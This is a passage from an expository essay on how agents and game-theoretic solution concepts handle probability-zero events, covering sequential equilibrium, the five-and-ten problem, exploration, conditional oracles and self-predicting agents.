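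Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that sequential equilibrium requires players' strategies to be best for them but lets their beliefs after unexpected acts be largely arbitrary. His stricter alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a set of strategies to be a sequential equilibrium under every belief the limits allow. Neither breakfast equilibrium meets this standard, because fighting is a mistake if the surly type slipped. Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that discarding beliefs at odds with the other players' interests can make the concept less demanding, and in the beer–quiche game may make it equivalent to sequential equilibrium.

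He also allows a solution to leave some actions unspecified. In one of his games, the first player can end the game at once, and doing so is best whatever the second player would have done. The outcome is then certain without any assumption about the second player's beliefs.

Economists face the same problem with prices. In the market studied in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), one party quotes a price and the other uses it as evidence of what an asset is worth. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the second party should believe after seeing a price that the first party never quotes, but that belief affects which prices the first party does quote. The paper requires these beliefs to come from the same sequence of small perturbations for every private signal the second party might receive.

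### Games with infinitely many signals

*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) describes a game in which the choice of version alone changes a player's payoff. Nature draws two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees the first number and chooses −1 or 1. Player 2 sees only this choice, then also chooses −1 or 1. Player 1's payoff is the product of the two choices, and player 2's is her own choice multiplied by the second number.

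The second number averages 1 and nobody has any evidence about it, so it seems player 2 should always choose 1. Player 1 should then choose 1 as well, and each can expect a payoff of 1.

But one version of the conditional distribution makes the second number certain to be −1 when the first is exactly −1. Suppose player 1 chooses 1 in that case and −1 otherwise. If player 2 sees a 1, she concludes that both numbers are −1 and chooses −1. If she sees a −1, she chooses 1. Player 1 now gets −1 whatever he does, so he has no reason to change his strategy, and player 2 still expects 1. Changing the posterior at a single value, as Bob did, has lowered player 1's payoff from 1 to −1.

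Myerson and Reny exclude this equilibrium by requiring, as the product recipe does, that any small changes to the distributions of the two numbers be independent.

Extending sequential equilibrium to such games is difficult because a player can't give positive probability to uncountably many acts at once. Myerson and Reny therefore replace sequences of strategies with nets, a more general kind of limit in which each act eventually gets positive probability, though never all at once. They also require players only to come within a small ε of the best possible payoff, because exact equilibria may not exist.

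Another of their examples shows that perturbing the players' strategies isn't enough. Player 1 chooses either −1 or a number between 0 and 1, and −1 is always his best choice. If he chooses −1, player 2 sees a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise she sees the number he chose. If we work out her belief on seeing 0.3 by giving player 1 a tiny chance of choosing exactly 0.3, she should be certain that he chose it, because the random number equals 0.3 with probability zero.

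The same reasoning applies to every number she could see. Before looking, she is certain that player 1 chose −1, and after looking she is certain that he didn't. Acting on the second belief gives her −1/2 when she could have had 1/2. Each observation has probability zero, but she is wrong after every one of them, as was the agent that used 1/3 on every meridian circle. Myerson and Reny avoid this by perturbing the random number too.

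Whether an exact value matters can also depend on how precisely a player can act. In a third example, nature draws a random number, player 1 sees it and names a number, and player 2 sees both and names one too. Each player gets 1 if all three numbers match, and nothing otherwise. If both players choose at random, nature's number and player 1's match with probability zero, so player 2's response to a match doesn't affect the expected payoffs. Her response would matter if player 1 copied nature's number, because a match would then be certain. But if his choices always miss their target by a tiny random amount, he can't give a match positive probability, and her response to it no longer matters.

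### The five-and-ten problem

An agent's own act can also be the probability-zero event. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* describes, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Evidential decision theory rates each act by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is zero divided by zero.

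Any value is then compatible with the agent's beliefs. If the agent assigns $0, it will take the $5, as it expected. If it assigns $10, it will take the $10, and its certainty will have been mistaken. Two assignments that differ only given a null event therefore lead to different amounts of money. The result about versions doesn't apply, because the agent's choice determines which act has probability zero.

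A similar problem affects agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose an agent will take the $5 if it proves the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If it found such a proof, it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So the statement would be true if the agent proved it. If the agent can prove this, then by Löb's theorem the statement itself is provable, and an agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

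### Exploration

If the agent is never certain of its act, the conditional expectation is defined, but it may not be sensible. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a machine almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is therefore a sign of damage, which would have many other bad consequences. Suppose the right path is worth 10 to a working machine and the left path is worth 5, but a damaged machine gets nothing. The ratio formula then gives the right path an expected value of zero, because the machine takes it only when damaged.

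In epsilon-exploration, the agent instead takes each act at random with some small probability. If it sometimes takes the $10 this way, it learns that doing so gets it $10, and it then prefers that bill the rest of the time. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft caused by rare random exploration may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a one-off. But an applicant who normally steals won't get the job. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as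 a matter of policy.

### Conditional oracles

The post *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* keeps evidential decision theory but takes a limit, much as sequential equilibrium does. It builds on reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. In the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which keeps it accurate even about programs that react to its answers.

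A conditional oracle answers questions about the probability of one program's output given another's. When the condition has probability zero, any answer counts as accurate, so an agent that consults such an oracle can still get stuck with the $5. The post repairs this in three steps:

1. Start with oracles that give every possible set of answers positive probability. The agent bases its choice on the answers, so it takes each bill with positive probability.
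2. Find the answers that would be correct about the agent's behaviour in that case. Taking the $10 always gives the better result, so the correct answer is that the $10 is better.
3. Let the oracles approach one that is accurate about its own answers, and accept only an oracle that one can reach as such a limit.

The answer in step 2 is the same at every stage, so it also holds in the limit, and the agent takes the $10 with probability one. The post compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a game theory concept that tests strategies against small mistakes.

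A comment on the post describes a case where the method fails. An agent chooses among three acts by making up to two decisions. It first either takes an outcome worth 0 or continues to a second decision, between outcomes worth 1/2 and 1. In one stable solution, the agent always continues and then always chooses 1/2. It doesn't choose 1 because, in the approximations, it is more likely to take 0 at the first decision when it chooses 1 at the second. The probability of this tends to zero, but it still affects the choice, as the receiver's threat to fight does in the quiche equilibrium.

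Another commenter suggests that an agent could take the $10 whenever it can prove from its model of the world that it won't. Someone explains in reply why oracles can't generally support such a rule. Suppose a program performs an act exactly when the oracle reports that the act has probability zero. Either answer from the oracle would be wrong, because the program performs the act if the oracle reports that its probability is zero and never performs it if the oracle reports that it isn't.

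### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Recent theories of agents that predict their own actions have the same gap. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an agent has a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. To choose its next action, the agent uses the probability of what it will observe given its history and that action. This conditional probability is undefined for any action to which the agent gives probability zero.

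Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement, but the resulting expectations can still be poor. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.99 to a universe in which it takes the $5 and gets $5, and 0.01 to one in which its action is random and its reward is equally likely to be $0, $1, $5 or $10. The agent can take the $10 only in the random universe, so it expects $4 from doing so and takes the $5 instead.

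Self-AIXI, an earlier model of a self-predicting agent, has separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment. The environment model takes an action as an input, so it predicts the action's results without dividing by the probability that the agent will choose it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that this makes Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, one that rates an action by its effects and ignores what the action reveals about similar agents. A prediction can be defined and still be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent might be convinced that any departure from its present policy would be catastrophic. It would then never depart from that policy, so it would never get the evidence to correct its belief.

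Meulemans and colleagues' own agents can also lose the grain of uncertainty in the limit, because an agent's credence in acting differently can tend to zero as it learns to predict its own fixed policy. They define the missing conditional probabilities with a "conditional completion", which takes them as limits from models that give every action positive probability. Different sequences of models can have different limits, just as different rates of mistakes did in the breakfast example.

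Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets nothing. Each copy is certain that both will cooperate, so it gives its own defection probability zero. If one copy defected, the other would cooperate with some probability r. Defecting is therefore worth 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r and cooperating is worth 3, so a copy should cooperate if r is below 1/2 and defect if r is above 1/2.
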